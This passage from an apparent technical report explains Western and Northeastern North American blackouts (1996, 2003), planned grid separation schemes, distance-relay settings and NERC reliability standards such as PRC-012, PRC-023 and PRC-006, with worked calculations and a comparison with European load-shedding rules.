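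Power began to swing between the Northwest and California about once every four and a half seconds, a little more strongly each time. After some 70 seconds the swings reached about 1,000 MW, voltage at the Oregon end of the intertie collapsed, and relays tripped all three lines. Some of the power then surged around the eastern side of the grid, through Idaho, Utah and Colorado towards Arizona and southern California. Within about two seconds, generators fell out of step and relays separated the Southwest from Utah and Colorado, and northern California from southern California.

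Alberta broke away nearly six minutes later. Frequency in the northern island was high, so governors in Alberta reduced output. The province drew more power from British Columbia to replace that output, until the tie between them overloaded and tripped.

| Island | Demand lost | Generation lost | Customers affected | Lowest or highest frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 2,099 MW | 5,689 MW | 209,858 | 60.9 Hz |
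| Northern California | 11,602 MW | 7,937 MW | 2,892,343 | 58.3 and 60.7 Hz |
| Southern | 15,820 MW | 13,497 MW | 4,195,972 | 58.5 and 61.3 Hz |
| Alberta | 968 MW | 146 MW | 191,904 | 59.0 and 60.4 Hz |
| Total | 30,489 MW | 27,269 MW | about 7.49 million | |

The lost imports explain only part of the damage in California and the Southwest. Before the break-up, the two southern islands were receiving about 8,250 MW from the north: 4,350 MW over the intertie, 1,050 MW over the eastern lines and 2,850 MW over a direct-current line to Los Angeles. They lost 27,400 MW of demand, more than three times the lost imports. Power stations inside the islands had also tripped, removing 21,400 MW of generation. The July break-up had opened the same intertie without such widespread loss of generation in the south.

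Reconnection was slow. In northern California, relays shed all ten blocks of demand, about half the total. Some customers were reconnected automatically after a few minutes, but frequency fell again and the relays disconnected them a second time. Frequency then stayed near 59.5 Hz for about 75 minutes, too low to rejoin the northern island. Dispatchers cut off another 2,524 MW by hand, starting at 5:22 p.m., and closed the first line to Oregon at 6:18 p.m. Some customers waited about nine hours for power.

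### A separation scheme out of service

The West already had a plan, the Northeast/Southeast Separation Scheme, for splitting the grid along its north-south boundary. If the intertie failed, the scheme would open the lines between the Rocky Mountain states and the Southwest so that power could not surge round the eastern side. But after a new line between California and Oregon was completed, the utilities kept the scheme in service only under certain loading conditions or when the new line was out, and it was off on 10 August.

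The grid split along that boundary anyway, one to two seconds later than the scheme would have done it. The delay mattered because generators on the two sides were falling out of step. Just before the lines between northern and southern California opened, voltage at the southern end had dropped to 40% of normal.

Mark Bonsall, WSCC's chairman, told the House Committee on Resources that the heavy losses in the south happened because the islanding was not fully controlled. WSCC's task force wrote only that the scheme might have lessened the impact in the southern island. The evidence supports this more cautious claim, since the task force also found poor coordination between load shedding and generator protection, which an earlier split would not have fixed.

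The utilities put the scheme back in service at 1:01 a.m. the next day. It depended on several companies acting together, but Pacific Gas and Electric did not tell Sierra Pacific, a Nevada utility, about the change. Sierra Pacific enabled its part about three days later.

WSCC noted that recommendations on controlled islanding made after earlier disturbances had still not been carried through. According to a white paper from CERTS, a research consortium on grid reliability, WSCC had received reports in earlier years of all the technical problems it identified in August. The consortium blamed a long decline in the utilities' planning staff and budgets.

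### The West's planned islands today

The current version of the scheme, WECC-1, opens the remaining alternating-current lines between north and south when the grid loses major ties between them, according to WECC's *2024-2026 Underfrequency Load Shedding Program Assessment* (2026). The direct-current lines stay connected because the grids at their two ends do not have to be synchronized. The northern island runs from British Columbia and Alberta to Utah and Colorado. The southern island includes all of California, along with Arizona, New Mexico, southern Nevada, El Paso and part of Mexico.

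Henneberg, Paull and Nuthalapati (2017), in *Introduction to Remedial Action Schemes (RAS) in the West*, explain that the scheme then trips generation in the Northwest and demand in California, some of it from large water pumps, to balance the two halves. The scheme also switches on the "dynamic brake" at Chief Joseph Dam in Washington State, a bank of resistors that briefly absorbs surplus power and slows the generators.

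The boundary looks reasonable on WECC's figures. In its model of a heavily loaded summer day, the southern island has 105,974 MW of generation for 107,056 MW of demand, a shortage of about 1%. The northern island has a surplus of nearly 9%. These figures apply before WECC models any further loss of generation.

It is unclear whether WECC-1 has ever split the grid in a real emergency. The main evidence for the scheme comes from WECC's simulations, which also underlie its load-shedding plan. In these simulations, frequency stayed within the required limits in both islands even when generation fell 25% short of demand. But some early runs ended in voltage collapse. The analysts corrected models and, in some cases, spread the generator losses over a few seconds, reasoning that so many generators would not trip at the same instant.

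### The standard for remedial action schemes

WECC-1 is one of many remedial action schemes. According to the official definition given by WECC, these schemes "detect predetermined system conditions and automatically take corrective actions". Most trip a generator or disconnect some demand without splitting the grid. AESO's *Major WECC Remedial Action Schemes (RAS)* (2026), a list from Alberta's grid operator, has 27 entries for the West. Ordinary under-frequency relays, each acting on its own measurement, do not normally count as remedial action schemes, but WECC (2021) notes that centrally controlled load shedding typically does.

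Utilities use these schemes because they cost less than new lines or power stations and are quicker to install. The alternative is to send less power over the existing lines. After the August blackout, WSCC lowered the limit on the California–Oregon Intertie from 4,800 to 3,200 MW. A Pacific Gas and Electric executive told the congressional hearing that the company was bearing costs of $100,000 a day. A scheme that trips generators the moment a line fails can allow a higher limit, but the grid then depends on the scheme working.

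FERC found NERC's first standard for reviewing remedial action schemes unenforceable, according to Henneberg and Erwin's *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*. FERC called it a "fill-in-the-blank" standard because it left regional bodies to write the criteria later. FERC approved a replacement in 2017.

The replacement, NERC's *PRC-012-2* (2023), contains three requirements that bear directly on planned separation:

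- **Periodic evaluation.** Planning coordinators must re-evaluate each scheme at least every five years. An early draft, NERC's *PRC-012-2* (2015), gives the reason: new lines or different operating conditions can make a scheme less effective or change its effect on the grid.
- **Failure of one component.** If a single part of the scheme fails when the scheme should act, the grid must still meet the performance requirements for the event in question.
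- **Accidental operation.** If a single malfunction sets the scheme off, the grid must remain stable and must not cascade. Equipment loadings and voltages must also stay within their limits.

Schemes with "limited impact" are exempt from the last two tests. To qualify, a scheme must be unable to cause or contribute to a cascade, an uncontrolled separation or a voltage collapse, whether it acts by mistake or fails to act.

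Designing for one test makes the other harder to pass. Suppose two detectors monitor the same lines and either can trigger a split. The scheme still works if one fails, but a false signal from one is enough to split the grid. If a split requires signals from both, one false signal does nothing, but one failed detector blocks the scheme. If there are three detectors and a split requires signals from any two, the scheme tolerates either error. The rest of the scheme needs similar protection, because a spare detector doesn't help if a breaker sticks.

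PRC-012 applies only to schemes that utilities have chosen to install. It does not require anyone to have a plan for splitting the grid.

### The case against splitting the grid

A false trigger can cause a blackout by splitting a healthy grid, because the separation scheme then trips generators and disconnects customers to correct the imbalance the split created. After the August 1996 blackout, WSCC's task force asked for a study of this danger and of the scheme's possible benefits.

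Remedial action schemes can have large effects even when they are triggered correctly. Reynolds, in *Canada/US Separation Event*, describes two faults on the same 500-kilovolt line between British Columbia and Washington State, on 16 and 26 October 2017, probably caused by dirty insulators. Each time, remedial action schemes opened other ties, and the Western grid split at the Canadian border.

Separation also cuts each island off from support from neighbouring areas and leaves it with less inertia and spare generation than the whole grid. An island that depends heavily on imports may not survive. FERC and NERC (2012) found that a separation scheme at the San Onofre nuclear plant disconnected the San Diego area from the north during a cascade on 8 September 2011. The resulting island, which included part of Mexico, then collapsed.

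The engineers reply that planned separation is meant for a grid that is about to break up anyway. Bonsall called islanding a "safety net" that prevents a total blackout and shortens restoration. This argument is strong for 10 August 1996, because the ties opened within seconds and keeping the scheme off did not preserve the neighbours' support. It is weaker for a disturbance from which the grid might have recovered.

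Engineers can reduce the risk of a false split by arming a scheme only when flows are heavy enough to make it useful, but someone has to judge in advance which conditions are dangerous. The Western utilities had made that judgement before August 1996, and under their rules the scheme was off on the afternoon when the grid broke apart along the scheme's planned boundary.

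## Relays that spread the 2003 blackout and the limits then placed on them

The 1965 blackout began when backup relays near Niagara tripped lines that had no fault. On 14 August 2003, distance relays, the most common protection on transmission lines, did the same on a larger scale. They tripped one overloaded line after another in Ohio and Michigan, and a local emergency became a blackout across much of the Northeast. NERC later set a numerical limit on how easily such relays may trip.

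### How a distance relay works

A distance relay at one end of a line calculates impedance, in ohms, by dividing the voltage there by the current flowing into the line. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the relay treats a low impedance as a fault.

The reading also shows roughly how far away the fault is, because each mile of line adds about the same impedance. Suppose a 345-kilovolt line runs 100 miles from substation A to substation B, has an impedance of 0.6 ohms per mile and can carry 1,500 amperes. The relay at A reads 30 ohms for a short circuit halfway along the line and 60 ohms for one at B. The voltage between one conductor and the ground is normally 345,000 ÷ √3, or about 199,000 volts, so at full load the relay reads 199,000 ÷ 1,500, or about 133 ohms.

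Engineers divide the relay's reach into zones, each with its own time delay:

| Zone | Reach | Delay | Setting in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 80% of the line | None | 48 ohms |
| 2 | The whole line and slightly beyond | A few tenths of a second | 75 ohms |
| 3 | Well beyond the line | 1–2 s | 150 ohms |

Zone 1 stops short of B because a small measuring error could otherwise make the relay at A trip for a fault on the next line. The delays let the relay nearest a fault trip first. If a tree falls on the next line just past B, the relay at B trips that line in less than a tenth of a second. The relay at A also detects the fault, in its zone 2, but the fault disappears before A's timer runs out. If the breaker at B sticks, A's timer runs out and A's relay opens the line from A to B, so A no longer feeds the fault.

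Zone 3 has to reach a long way because current from other lines makes a distant fault look farther away to the relay. A fault 50 miles beyond B is 90 ohms from A. If 1,000 amps flow from A and another 2,000 amps join at B, then 3,000 amps flow through the last 30 ohms. The voltage at A is 1,000 × 60 + 3,000 × 30 = 150,000 volts, so the relay reads 150 ohms instead of 90. To back up this fault, zone 3 must therefore reach 150 ohms, which is more than the reading at full load.

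The relay does not trip at full load because it also measures the angle between voltage and current. In alternating current the current usually peaks a little after the voltage. Engineers express the lag as an angle, and in ordinary loads it is seldom much above 30°. In a short circuit on a long line it is nearer 85°. A common type of relay has a circular zone, which reaches furthest at 85° and less far at other angles:

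reach at a given angle = full reach × cos(85° − angle)

A zone 3 set to 150 ohms reaches only about 86 ohms at 30°, so the full-load reading of 133 ohms lies outside it. But if the current rises to 150% of the rating and the voltage falls to 85% of normal, the reading drops to about 75 ohms and the relay trips a line that has no fault.

Engineers call a relay dependable if it acts on every real fault, and secure if it does not act otherwise. A longer reach makes a relay more dependable but less secure. This tradeoff is reasonable on a normal day. A fault that stays connected can destroy equipment and endanger people, whereas an unnecessary trip usually does little harm, because operators run the grid so that it can lose any one line. The tradeoff is much worse when several lines are already out and the rest are overloaded, because the grid may be unable to withstand losing another.

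### Backup relays on 14 August 2003

By four o'clock that afternoon, lines around Cleveland had been tripping for an hour, shifting load onto the remaining lines. These included the 345-kilovolt Sammis–Star line, one of the main routes into northern Ohio. A zone 3 relay tripped Sammis–Star at 4:05:57 p.m.

When the relay tripped the Sammis–Star line, the U.S.-Canada Task Force found, there was no fault on the line and no large power swing. The relay operated as designed. The flow was above the line's emergency rating, the voltage was low, and the line was carrying almost ten times as much reactive power as earlier in the day. The extra reactive power increased the angle between voltage and current, which brought the relay's reading closer to that of a fault.

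For three minutes the grid settled after each loss. At 4:08:59 p.m., a line through central Ohio tripped on a real fault and closed again, but a zone 3 relay soon tripped it again. At 4:09:06, a zone 3 relay tripped the East Lima–Fostoria Central line, where voltage had fallen to 80% of normal. Power then had to reach Cleveland and Toledo through Michigan, and the flow from Michigan into northern Ohio jumped from 200 MW to as much as 2,300 MW.

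At 4:10:36 p.m., three lines in southern Michigan tripped in less than a second. Engineers in Michigan had set some zone 2 relays to work like zone 3 relays, reaching more than 200% past the end of the line, but without the usual backup delay. Two seconds later, a zone 3 relay opened the last 345-kilovolt link between northern Ohio and Pennsylvania. Power for Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit then surged the other way around Lake Erie, through New York and Ontario, and the flow from Ontario into Michigan reached 3,700 MW within a second.

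After the Sammis–Star line tripped, zone 3 relays and similar zone 2 relays tripped another thirteen important lines in less than five minutes. By 4:13 p.m. more than 508 generating units had shut down. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimated that the blackout affected an area with 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand.

The Task Force concluded in its final report that these relays did not cause the blackout but "greatly expanded and accelerated" its spread. Its main evidence was the Dale–West Canton line in Ohio, which carried 160% to 180% of its normal rating for 20 minutes before it tripped. The Task Force reasoned that without the relay trips, other overloaded lines might also have lasted 20 or 30 minutes before sagging into something, and the grid would probably have remained stable in the meantime. If this slower decline had lasted 15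 minutes to an hour, operators might have recognised the problem and disconnected enough demand in Ohio to end it.

It is less certain that they would have done so. The alarm system at FirstEnergy, the utility that served the Cleveland area, had failed early that afternoon. According to the company's logs, one operator knew of the failure at 2:14 p.m. and another learned of it only at 3:45 p.m. Cleveland and Akron also had no relays that shed load automatically when voltage fell too low. The Task Force thought that shedding 1,500 MW there before Sammis–Star tripped might have prevented the blackout.

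*August 14, 2003, Blackout*, NERC's investigation, concluded that after the loss of the Sammis–Star line the cascade would have been "difficult or impossible to stop with installed protection and controls." This fits the Task Force's finding, because the installed protection included the zone 3 relays. The relays' settings left nobody time to intervene. Different settings would have given operators time, but not information about what was happening.

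### Where the cascade stopped

Relays also helped to confine the blackout. Two lines between Pennsylvania and New York were 177 and 207 miles long. Zone 1 covers a fixed share of a line, so on a long line it spans more ohms and a power surge is more likely to enter it. Zone 1 also trips the line without delay. Both lines tripped at 4:10:39 p.m., and six seconds later the last major line between New Jersey and New York opened.

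The Northeast was now an island. Except through direct-current links with Quebec, it could no longer draw power from outside or send surges back, and the separation made its power shortage worse. The rest of the Eastern Interconnection was left with a surplus of about 3,700 MW that it had been exporting, and its frequency was 60.3 Hz, but it was not seriously affected.

The Task Force gave two other reasons why the cascade stopped spreading. Surges weaken as they travel, and a dense network of high-voltage lines spreads them out, so each line carries less of the extra flow. The 500-kilovolt grid in the mid-Atlantic states and the 765-kilovolt grid south of the blackout area therefore acted as barriers. The cascade had moved north through Michigan, where fewer lines shared the surge.

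Inside the island, the outcome in each fragment depended on the balance between its generation and demand. Automatic load shedding helped most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces keep their power. Western New York kept about half of its demand and generation. In other fragments, load shedding could not restore the balance, partly because the generators' own protection had disconnected them too readily.

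The Task Force also simulated planned separation of the kind used in the West and concluded that it would have been ineffective on 14 August. In the Northeast, the boundary between the areas that lost power and those that kept it depended largely on the length of the lines, their relay settings and the voltage at each end.

### The loadability rule

FERC's proposal for a rule on these relays, *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard*, defines loadability as their ability "to refrain from operating under load conditions." FERC approved the first version of the rule, NERC's PRC-023, on 18 March 2010. The rule covers lines of 200 kilovolts and above, and lower-voltage lines that planners identify as important.

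An owner can comply in several ways, depending on the type of circuit. Under the basic criterion, the relay must not trip at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating, using the rating period closest to four hours. Engineers check this with the voltage at 85% of normal and an angle of 30° between voltage and current. These values roughly represent a grid that is under stress but still connected, with overloaded lines, low voltage and a heavy flow of reactive power.

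For the 345-kilovolt line in the example, rated at 1,500 A, the calculation is:

voltage = 0.85 × 345,000 ÷ √3 ≈ 169,300 volts

current = 1.5 × 1,500 = 2,250 A

reading = 169,300 ÷ 2,250 ≈ 75 ohms

The relay must not treat 75 ohms at 30° as a fault. The example's zone 3, set to 150 ohms, reaches 86 ohms at that angle, which breaks the rule. The largest setting allowed is 75 ÷ cos(55°), or about 131 ohms. An auditor can check this from the relay's settings and the line's rating, without waiting for a disturbance.

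With its reach limited to 131 ohms, the relay at A no longer detects the fault 50 miles beyond B while other lines are feeding it. The owner cannot simply accept that gap, because PRC-023 still requires the line to have reliable protection against faults. One solution is a breaker-failure relay at B, which opens the surrounding breakers if one sticks, so that A's relay need not reach as far. Another is a relay whose zone excludes the angles typical of load. By 2003 many regions had already stopped using zone 3 relays on lines of 230 kilovolts and above.

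The rule still allows some trips on overload. At normal voltage, a relay set exactly at the limit would trip at about 176% of the line's rating. The Dale–West Canton line stayed in service for 20 minutes while carrying about that much.

The result also depends on the rating, which the line's owner provides. In August 2003 FirstEnergy rated Sammis–Star at 1,310 MVA. MISO and PJM, the organisations that coordinated the grid across the region, used a normal rating of 950 MVA for the same line. The Task Force could not determine when or why the figure had changed. Today's basic criterion would forbid the relay to trip at 51 ohms under FirstEnergy's rating, but only at 71 ohms or more under the lower one. A line whose rating is too low can therefore pass with a more sensitive relay.

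Engineers are still working out how to apply the standard consistently. *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* (Ndusorouwa, 2026) summarises the work of NERC's protection specialists. NERC published a technical reference with sample calculations for the current version, PRC-023-6, in March 2025. A separate guide to the main requirement, meant to make practice more uniform, was still awaiting approval in July 2026.

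PRC-023 tests a steady load and does not cover power swings. According to FERC's *Relay Performance During Stable Power Swings Reliability Standard*, the order that approved PRC-023 also directed NERC to develop a standard for stable power swings, from which the generators would recover if the lines stayed connected.

In the previous section's example of such a swing, the angle between two regions peaked at about 93° and then narrowed. If the remaining line made up all the impedance between the regions, a relay at one end would read about 69% of the line's impedance at the peak. The reading's angle puts it outside zone 1 but inside zone 2. Unless the swing recedes before zone 2's timer runs out, the relay trips the line and separates the regions, even though the swing was recoverable.

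### Hidden failures

A hidden failure is a defect in a relay that has no effect until a disturbance requires the relay to respond. In an older zone 3 relay, for example, the trip signal might have to pass through two contacts. One closes when the relay measures a fault, and the other closes when the timer runs out. If the timer's contact sticks shut, nothing happens while there is no fault, because the first contact is still open. But the next fault anywhere in zone 3 trips the line at once, before the relay nearest the fault has cleared it, so the grid loses two lines instead of one.

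Such defects are dangerous because they show up when the grid is already under stress. A planner who has prepared for the loss of one line may not have prepared to lose a second at the same instant. A wrong setting can likewise stay hidden. The 375 MW setting at Niagara did no harm for almost three years, until the flow on the line rose to that level.

Three NERC standards set out different ways to find these defects. PRC-027, which covers coordination, requires owners to have a process for developing relay settings that includes exchanging proposed settings with the owners of neighbouring equipment. Settings that once worked together can stop doing so when a new line or power station changes the fault currents. At least every six calendar years, owners must therefore either repeat the coordination study or compare present fault currents with a baseline. If the currents have changed by 15%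 or more, they must do a new study.

PRC-005, the maintenance standard, requires owners to test relays that do not monitor themselves at least every six calendar years, and many self-monitoring digital relays at least every twelve. Owners must also check the instruments that supply the relay's measurements, the batteries, the communication links and the wiring to the breaker. Such tests can find the stuck timer contact, but they would not have found the problem with the zone 3 relays in 2003, because those relays worked exactly as set.

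Revising the maintenance standard has been slow. In October 2021, NERC accepted a request to change it, partly to cover newer types of backup power supply that the current text omits. The first draft won only 35% support in the industry's ballot, and Ndusorouwa had no progress to report in July 2026.

PRC-004 applies after a relay has operated. The owner generally has 120 days from the opening of a breaker to determine whether its protection misoperated. After finding the cause, the owner has 60 days to write a correction plan and assess whether its equipment elsewhere has the same defect. Exceptions apply where the cause is beyond the owner's control or further work would not improve reliability. Under this standard, owners discover a hidden failure only after it has caused a misoperation, but investigating one incident can reveal the same fault in many other relays.

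### How often relays misoperate

ReliabilityFirst, the regional body for much of the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic area, explains in its *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* that NERC calculates the misoperation rate by dividing misoperations by the total number of times protection systems operated. Late trips also count as misoperations.

In the Western grid, WECC counted 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations in the fourth quarter of 2025, or 4.3%. Bernhagen, in *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, reports a rate of nearly 6% for the Midwest Reliability Organization's region in 2024, the lowest in six years, and projects a similar rate for 2025.

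Misoperations are much more common in serious disturbances. NERC's *M-9 Protection System Misoperations* states that they helped spread nearly all major failures not caused by severe weather. RTO Insider's *IESO Reliability Compliance Plan Focuses on CIP, Modeling, IBRs* (2026) reports that misoperations were involved in 34 of the 60 transmission-related events NERC recorded in 2024 (57%), and in 46 of 70 in 2023 (66%).

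Part of the explanation is that one disturbance can require many protection systems to operate. If each has a 5% chance of misoperating, independently of the others, a disturbance that requires ten to operate has a 40% chance of at least one misoperation. A misoperation also makes a disturbance larger, and so more likely to appear in the statistics.

NERC attributed the improvement between 2023 and 2024 to task forces, workshops and analysis. With so few events, the fall from 66% to 57% could easily be chance. The regional rates are based on more data, but they count only relays that operated or should have operated, so a relay with a stuck timer contact is not counted until a fault occurs within its reach.

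*NERC MISOPS*, a study by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found that unnecessary trips were by far the most common type of misoperation and that most misoperations involved line protection. This is to be expected when engineers favour dependability, because a line often has two or more sets of relays, any of which can open the breaker. One faulty set is enough to cause an unnecessary trip, but the line fails to trip only if every set fails together. NERC's protection specialists plan to publish their first annual analysis of misoperations by the end of 2026, focusing on incorrect settings and relay failures.

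## Load shedding becomes a binding and testable standard

The 2005 law made reliability standards mandatory by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Under that section FERC can enforce the standards itself as well as through NERC.

The rule for under-frequency load shedding took seven more years. In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards that NERC had filed, but it left PRC-006, on the design of load-shedding programmes, undecided. FERC's *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding and Load Shedding Plans Reliability Standards* (2012), the order that approved a later version, explains that NERC had not submitted the regional procedures the 2007 version depended on. That version was a "fill-in-the-blank" standard, like the first one for remedial action schemes, and told regional bodies to develop a programme and assess it every five years. The version approved in May 2012 contained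 the first performance criteria that applied to every load-shedding programme in the country.

The current version, PRC-006-5, took effect on 1 April 2021. It was still in use in mid-2026, when WECC was deciding when an amendment to it would take effect, according to WECC's *Unofficial Comment Form* (2026). Alberta has its own version, PRC-006-AB-5, which takes effect on 1 July 2028.

### Islands and the design shortage

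Most of the duties fall on planning coordinators. They must first write down criteria for identifying parts of the grid that might break away as islands (requirement R1). The criteria must consider past disturbances and system studies.

Each coordinator then picks the islands to design for (R2). These must include any that meet its criteria and any that a relay scheme is designed to create, such as the two halves of the Western grid under WECC-1. They must also include one large island covering the coordinator's whole region or interconnection. Coordinators may redraw the border of this large island only by mutual consent. MISO, the Midwestern grid coordinator, told FERC that planners should not need their neighbours' consent. FERC kept the condition because two coordinators who moved a border separately could leave a piece of the grid that neither had studied.

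For each island, the coordinator must design a programme that copes with a shortage of up to 25% of load (R3). The standard defines the shortage as:

imbalance = (load − actual generation output) ÷ load

The island in the earlier example, with 10,000 MW of load and 7,500 MW of generation, is exactly 25% short. The words "up to" matter because a programme that handles the largest shortage can still fail in a smaller one by shedding too much load. In the other example, an island that was 13% short lost 21% of its load.

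Real islands can have deeper shortages than this test covers, and complying with PRC-006 gives no assurance that a programme will handle them. In northern California in August 1996, relays shed about half of all demand, and frequency still stayed too low for more than an hour.

A variance for Quebec replaces the 25% figure with a list of extreme events, including the loss of a whole power station, the loss of every line on a shared route, and a remedial action scheme that acts when it should not. No part of Quebec's grid could survive as an island if it were short of power, so planners there prepare for these large failures inside a single grid.

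### The frequency curves

The programme passes if simulated frequency stays between two curves, either for 60 seconds or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz. The limits depend on the time *t*, in seconds:

| Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| 58.0 Hz up to 2 s | 61.8 Hz up to 4 s |
| 57.83 + 0.575 × log *t* from 2 to 60 s | 62.21 − 0.686 × log *t* from 4 to 30 s |
| 59.3 Hz after 60 s | 60.7 Hz after 30 s |

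The logarithms are base 10. The lower limit rises to 58.4 Hz at 10 seconds and about 58.85 Hz at 60 seconds, so the programme can allow a deep dip in frequency only if it is brief.

In the worked example with H = 4 s, frequency bottomed out at just under 58.5 Hz after 0.74 s. The limit at that moment is 58.0 Hz, so the island passes with almost half a hertz to spare. If frequency had stuck at 58.5 Hz, it would have met the rising curve after about 14.6 s:

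57.83 + 0.575 × log *t* = 58.5, so log *t* ≈ 1.165 and *t* ≈ 14.6 s

But the frequency was climbing at 0.3 Hz per second, so it passed 59.3 Hz within three and a half seconds. With the same relay settings but H = 2 s, the island's frequency reached 57.74 Hz and the island failed at once. The simulation shows this difference, which an inspection of the relays would miss.

R3 also limits the ratio of voltage to frequency at larger generators and their transformers. The magnetic field in a machine's iron core grows with this ratio, and too strong a field overheats the machine. With normal voltage and frequency both counted as 1, the ratio may not exceed 1.18 for more than two seconds in total, or 1.10 for more than 45 seconds. At 58.5 Hz, frequency is 0.975 of normal, so a voltage 8% too high gives a ratio of about 1.11. Load shedding can raise voltage because lines that suddenly carry less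 power use up less reactive power. Where the programme calls for it, transmission owners must therefore switch equipment such as capacitors and reactors automatically to hold voltage down (R10).

### The simulation and its weak points

At least every five years, coordinators must check the design of each island's programme with a dynamic simulation, which calculates how frequency, voltage and machines change from moment to moment (R4). The simulation must include the trip settings of single generators above 20 MVA and plants above 75 MVA if they would disconnect within a pair of curves slightly wider than the performance curves. The lower of these wider curves starts at 57.8 Hz and runs 0.2 Hz below the performance curve. Coordinators may ignore a generator that trips only below it, because frequency never falls that low in a simulation that meets the standard. They must also model any automatic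 reconnection of customers that happens during the simulated period and affects the recovery.

In 2011 FERC worried about large generators that connect through local lines, because the standard does not explicitly cover them. A planner who did not know how these generators would behave might shed too much load and push frequency too high. The industry replied that the standard already covered about 95% of the capacity that utilities owned, and NERC added that planners' models generally included the rest. FERC accepted this explanation.

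Another worry was the accuracy of the models. Utilities said that no model of a large grid could be perfect. New York's grid operator warned that optimistic assumptions about how generators' governors respond could lead to wrong conclusions about how low the frequency would fall. FERC wrote that models should at least predict accurately how the system performs when load shedding acts, but PRC-006 gives no figure for how accurate they must be. The changes that WECC's analysts made after some early runs failed may have been sound, but they show how much the result depends on the modellers' judgement.

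FERC also asked whether generators that trip too early should have to arrange extra load shedding to compensate. Generator owners and utilities objected that no market for this existed and that some small islands might not have enough load to buy. FERC dropped the idea, so the national rule requires planners to account for early trips but does not prescribe a remedy, whereas NPCC's north-eastern standard requires compensatory shedding.

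If an island spans several coordinators' areas, they must coordinate their designs (R5). They can adopt a common programme or carry out a joint assessment. A coordinator may also do its own assessment, but if the design fails, it must send its recommended changes to the others and NERC. NERC had rated a breach of R5 as a medium risk, but raised the rating after FERC pointed out that a similar duty in an older standard was rated high.

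### From the design to the relays

A simulation is useful only if it matches the relays in the substations. Coordinators must keep a database of the programme and update it every calendar year, with no more than 15 months between updates (R6). They must share it within 30 days with any other coordinator in the same interconnection that requests it (R7). The companies that own the relays must supply the data on the coordinator's schedule (R8).

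Those companies, mostly transmission owners and local distribution companies, must provide the automatic tripping the programme assigns them (R9). They can comment on the programme in writing, and the coordinator must answer before finalising it (R14).

FERC also raised the problem of overlap with manual load shedding, which operators carry out under a separate standard. If the manual and automatic plans rely on the same feeders, relays may already have disconnected them, leaving the operator nothing to cut. Wisconsin Electric, a utility, thought it overly conservative to keep the feeders separate, and Florida's regional body argued that doing so might reduce the load available in an emergency. FERC nevertheless concluded that companies cannot plan to shed the same load twice.

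### Reviews and corrections

When an island forms and its frequency falls far enough to start load shedding, the coordinator has one year to assess how the equipment performed and whether the programme worked (R11). Coordinators who share the island must coordinate their assessments or report why their conclusions differ (R13). If the assessment finds deficiencies, the coordinator must reassess the programme's design within two years of the event (R12).

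This duty applies only if an island has formed, so a loss of generation that triggered shedding across a whole interconnection would not count. NERC told FERC that it would examine such an event under its general procedures for analysing disturbances, and FERC was satisfied with that.

FERC was less satisfied with the provisions for repairs, noting that a programme could keep a known defect for two years while the assessments went on, and that the text did not clearly require anyone to fix it afterwards. NERC said the coordinator would set a schedule that took account of companies' budgets. The Southwestern Power Administration, a federal power agency, suggested four years from the event as a reasonable limit. FERC set no limit, but ordered NERC to make explicit the duty to follow the coordinator's schedule. NERC added R15, which requires a corrective action plan whenever a programme fails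 a design assessment. The plan must be ready within the period allowed for the assessment, but the coordinator still sets the date for finishing the repairs.

The Western grid follows its own variance, which replaces most of the national requirements with jointly run ones. Because of a drafting decision, a western coordinator had to run the simulation but was not required to draw up a plan if the simulation failed. According to NERC and WECC's *Joint Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2020), R15 could not apply in the West because the three requirements that trigger it did not apply there. The variance contained western substitutes for those three requirements, but none for R15.

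An employee of Puget Sound Energy, a utility in Washington State, asked in May 2025 for the omission to be fixed. WECC's *Standard Authorization Request* (2025) calls the omission inadvertent and notes that a failed assessment could count as a violation, which the company would have to correct through enforcement proceedings instead of an ordinary plan. WECC's *Final Ballot Results* (2026) reports a weighted vote of 100% in favour, with 47 of 67 eligible voters taking part. The change will take effect at the start of the next quarter after regulators approve it.

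### Evidence and audits

Auditors check documents, because nobody can cut a quarter of the supply to a live grid to test its defences. Every requirement in PRC-006-5 has a matching "measure" that lists acceptable evidence. This includes dated simulation models and their results for the design assessment, and relay settings and spreadsheets of the load on each feeder for the relay owners.

NERC and the regional bodies can carry out scheduled audits and spot checks, investigate complaints, or require companies to certify their own compliance. Companies can also report their own violations. They must generally keep evidence dating back to the last audit, and reviews of real events for six calendar years.

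Two ratings then describe a violation. The risk factor is fixed for each requirement and reflects how much harm a breach could do to the grid. Designing, simulating and providing the load shedding all carry a high factor, while keeping the database carries a lower one. The severity level measures how far the company fell short. For R9, it depends on the share of the required shedding that the company provided:

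| Share provided | Severity |
|---|---|
| 95% to just under 100% | Lower |
| 90% to just under 95% | Moderate |
| 85% to just under 90% | High |
| Under 85% | Severe |

A company that should have 2,800 MW on its relays but has only 2,600 MW provides about 93% of the required amount, a moderate violation. With 2,350 MW it would provide 84%, a severe violation.

Other severity scales are cruder. For R3, the level depends on how many of the three limits (low frequency, high frequency and the voltage ratio) the programme misses. Two programmes that miss only the low-frequency limit get the same severity level, even if simulated frequency falls to 57.9 Hz in one and 56 Hz in the other.

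The wording of these scales can also change the rule by accident. NERC's original scale for late data began at five days, although R8 allows no delay. FERC objected that this amounted to a grace period, and NERC changed the scale.

### Europe's prescribed settings

The European Union instead set out the load-shedding steps themselves, in an annex to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* (2017), the code on emergencies and restoration. The steps differ between synchronous areas, the European term for grids whose generators turn in step. The annex includes a column for Great Britain because it was still in the EU when the Commission adopted the code.

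| Setting | Continental Europe | Nordic | Great Britain | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shedding must start at | 49.0 Hz | 48.7–48.8 Hz | 48.8 Hz | 48.85 Hz |
| Load to shed at the start | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Final mandatory level | 48.0 Hz | 48.0 Hz | 48.0 Hz | 48.5 Hz |
| Total load to shed by then | 45% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Tolerance, in percentage points | ±7 | ±10 | ±10 | ±7 |
| Minimum number of steps | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
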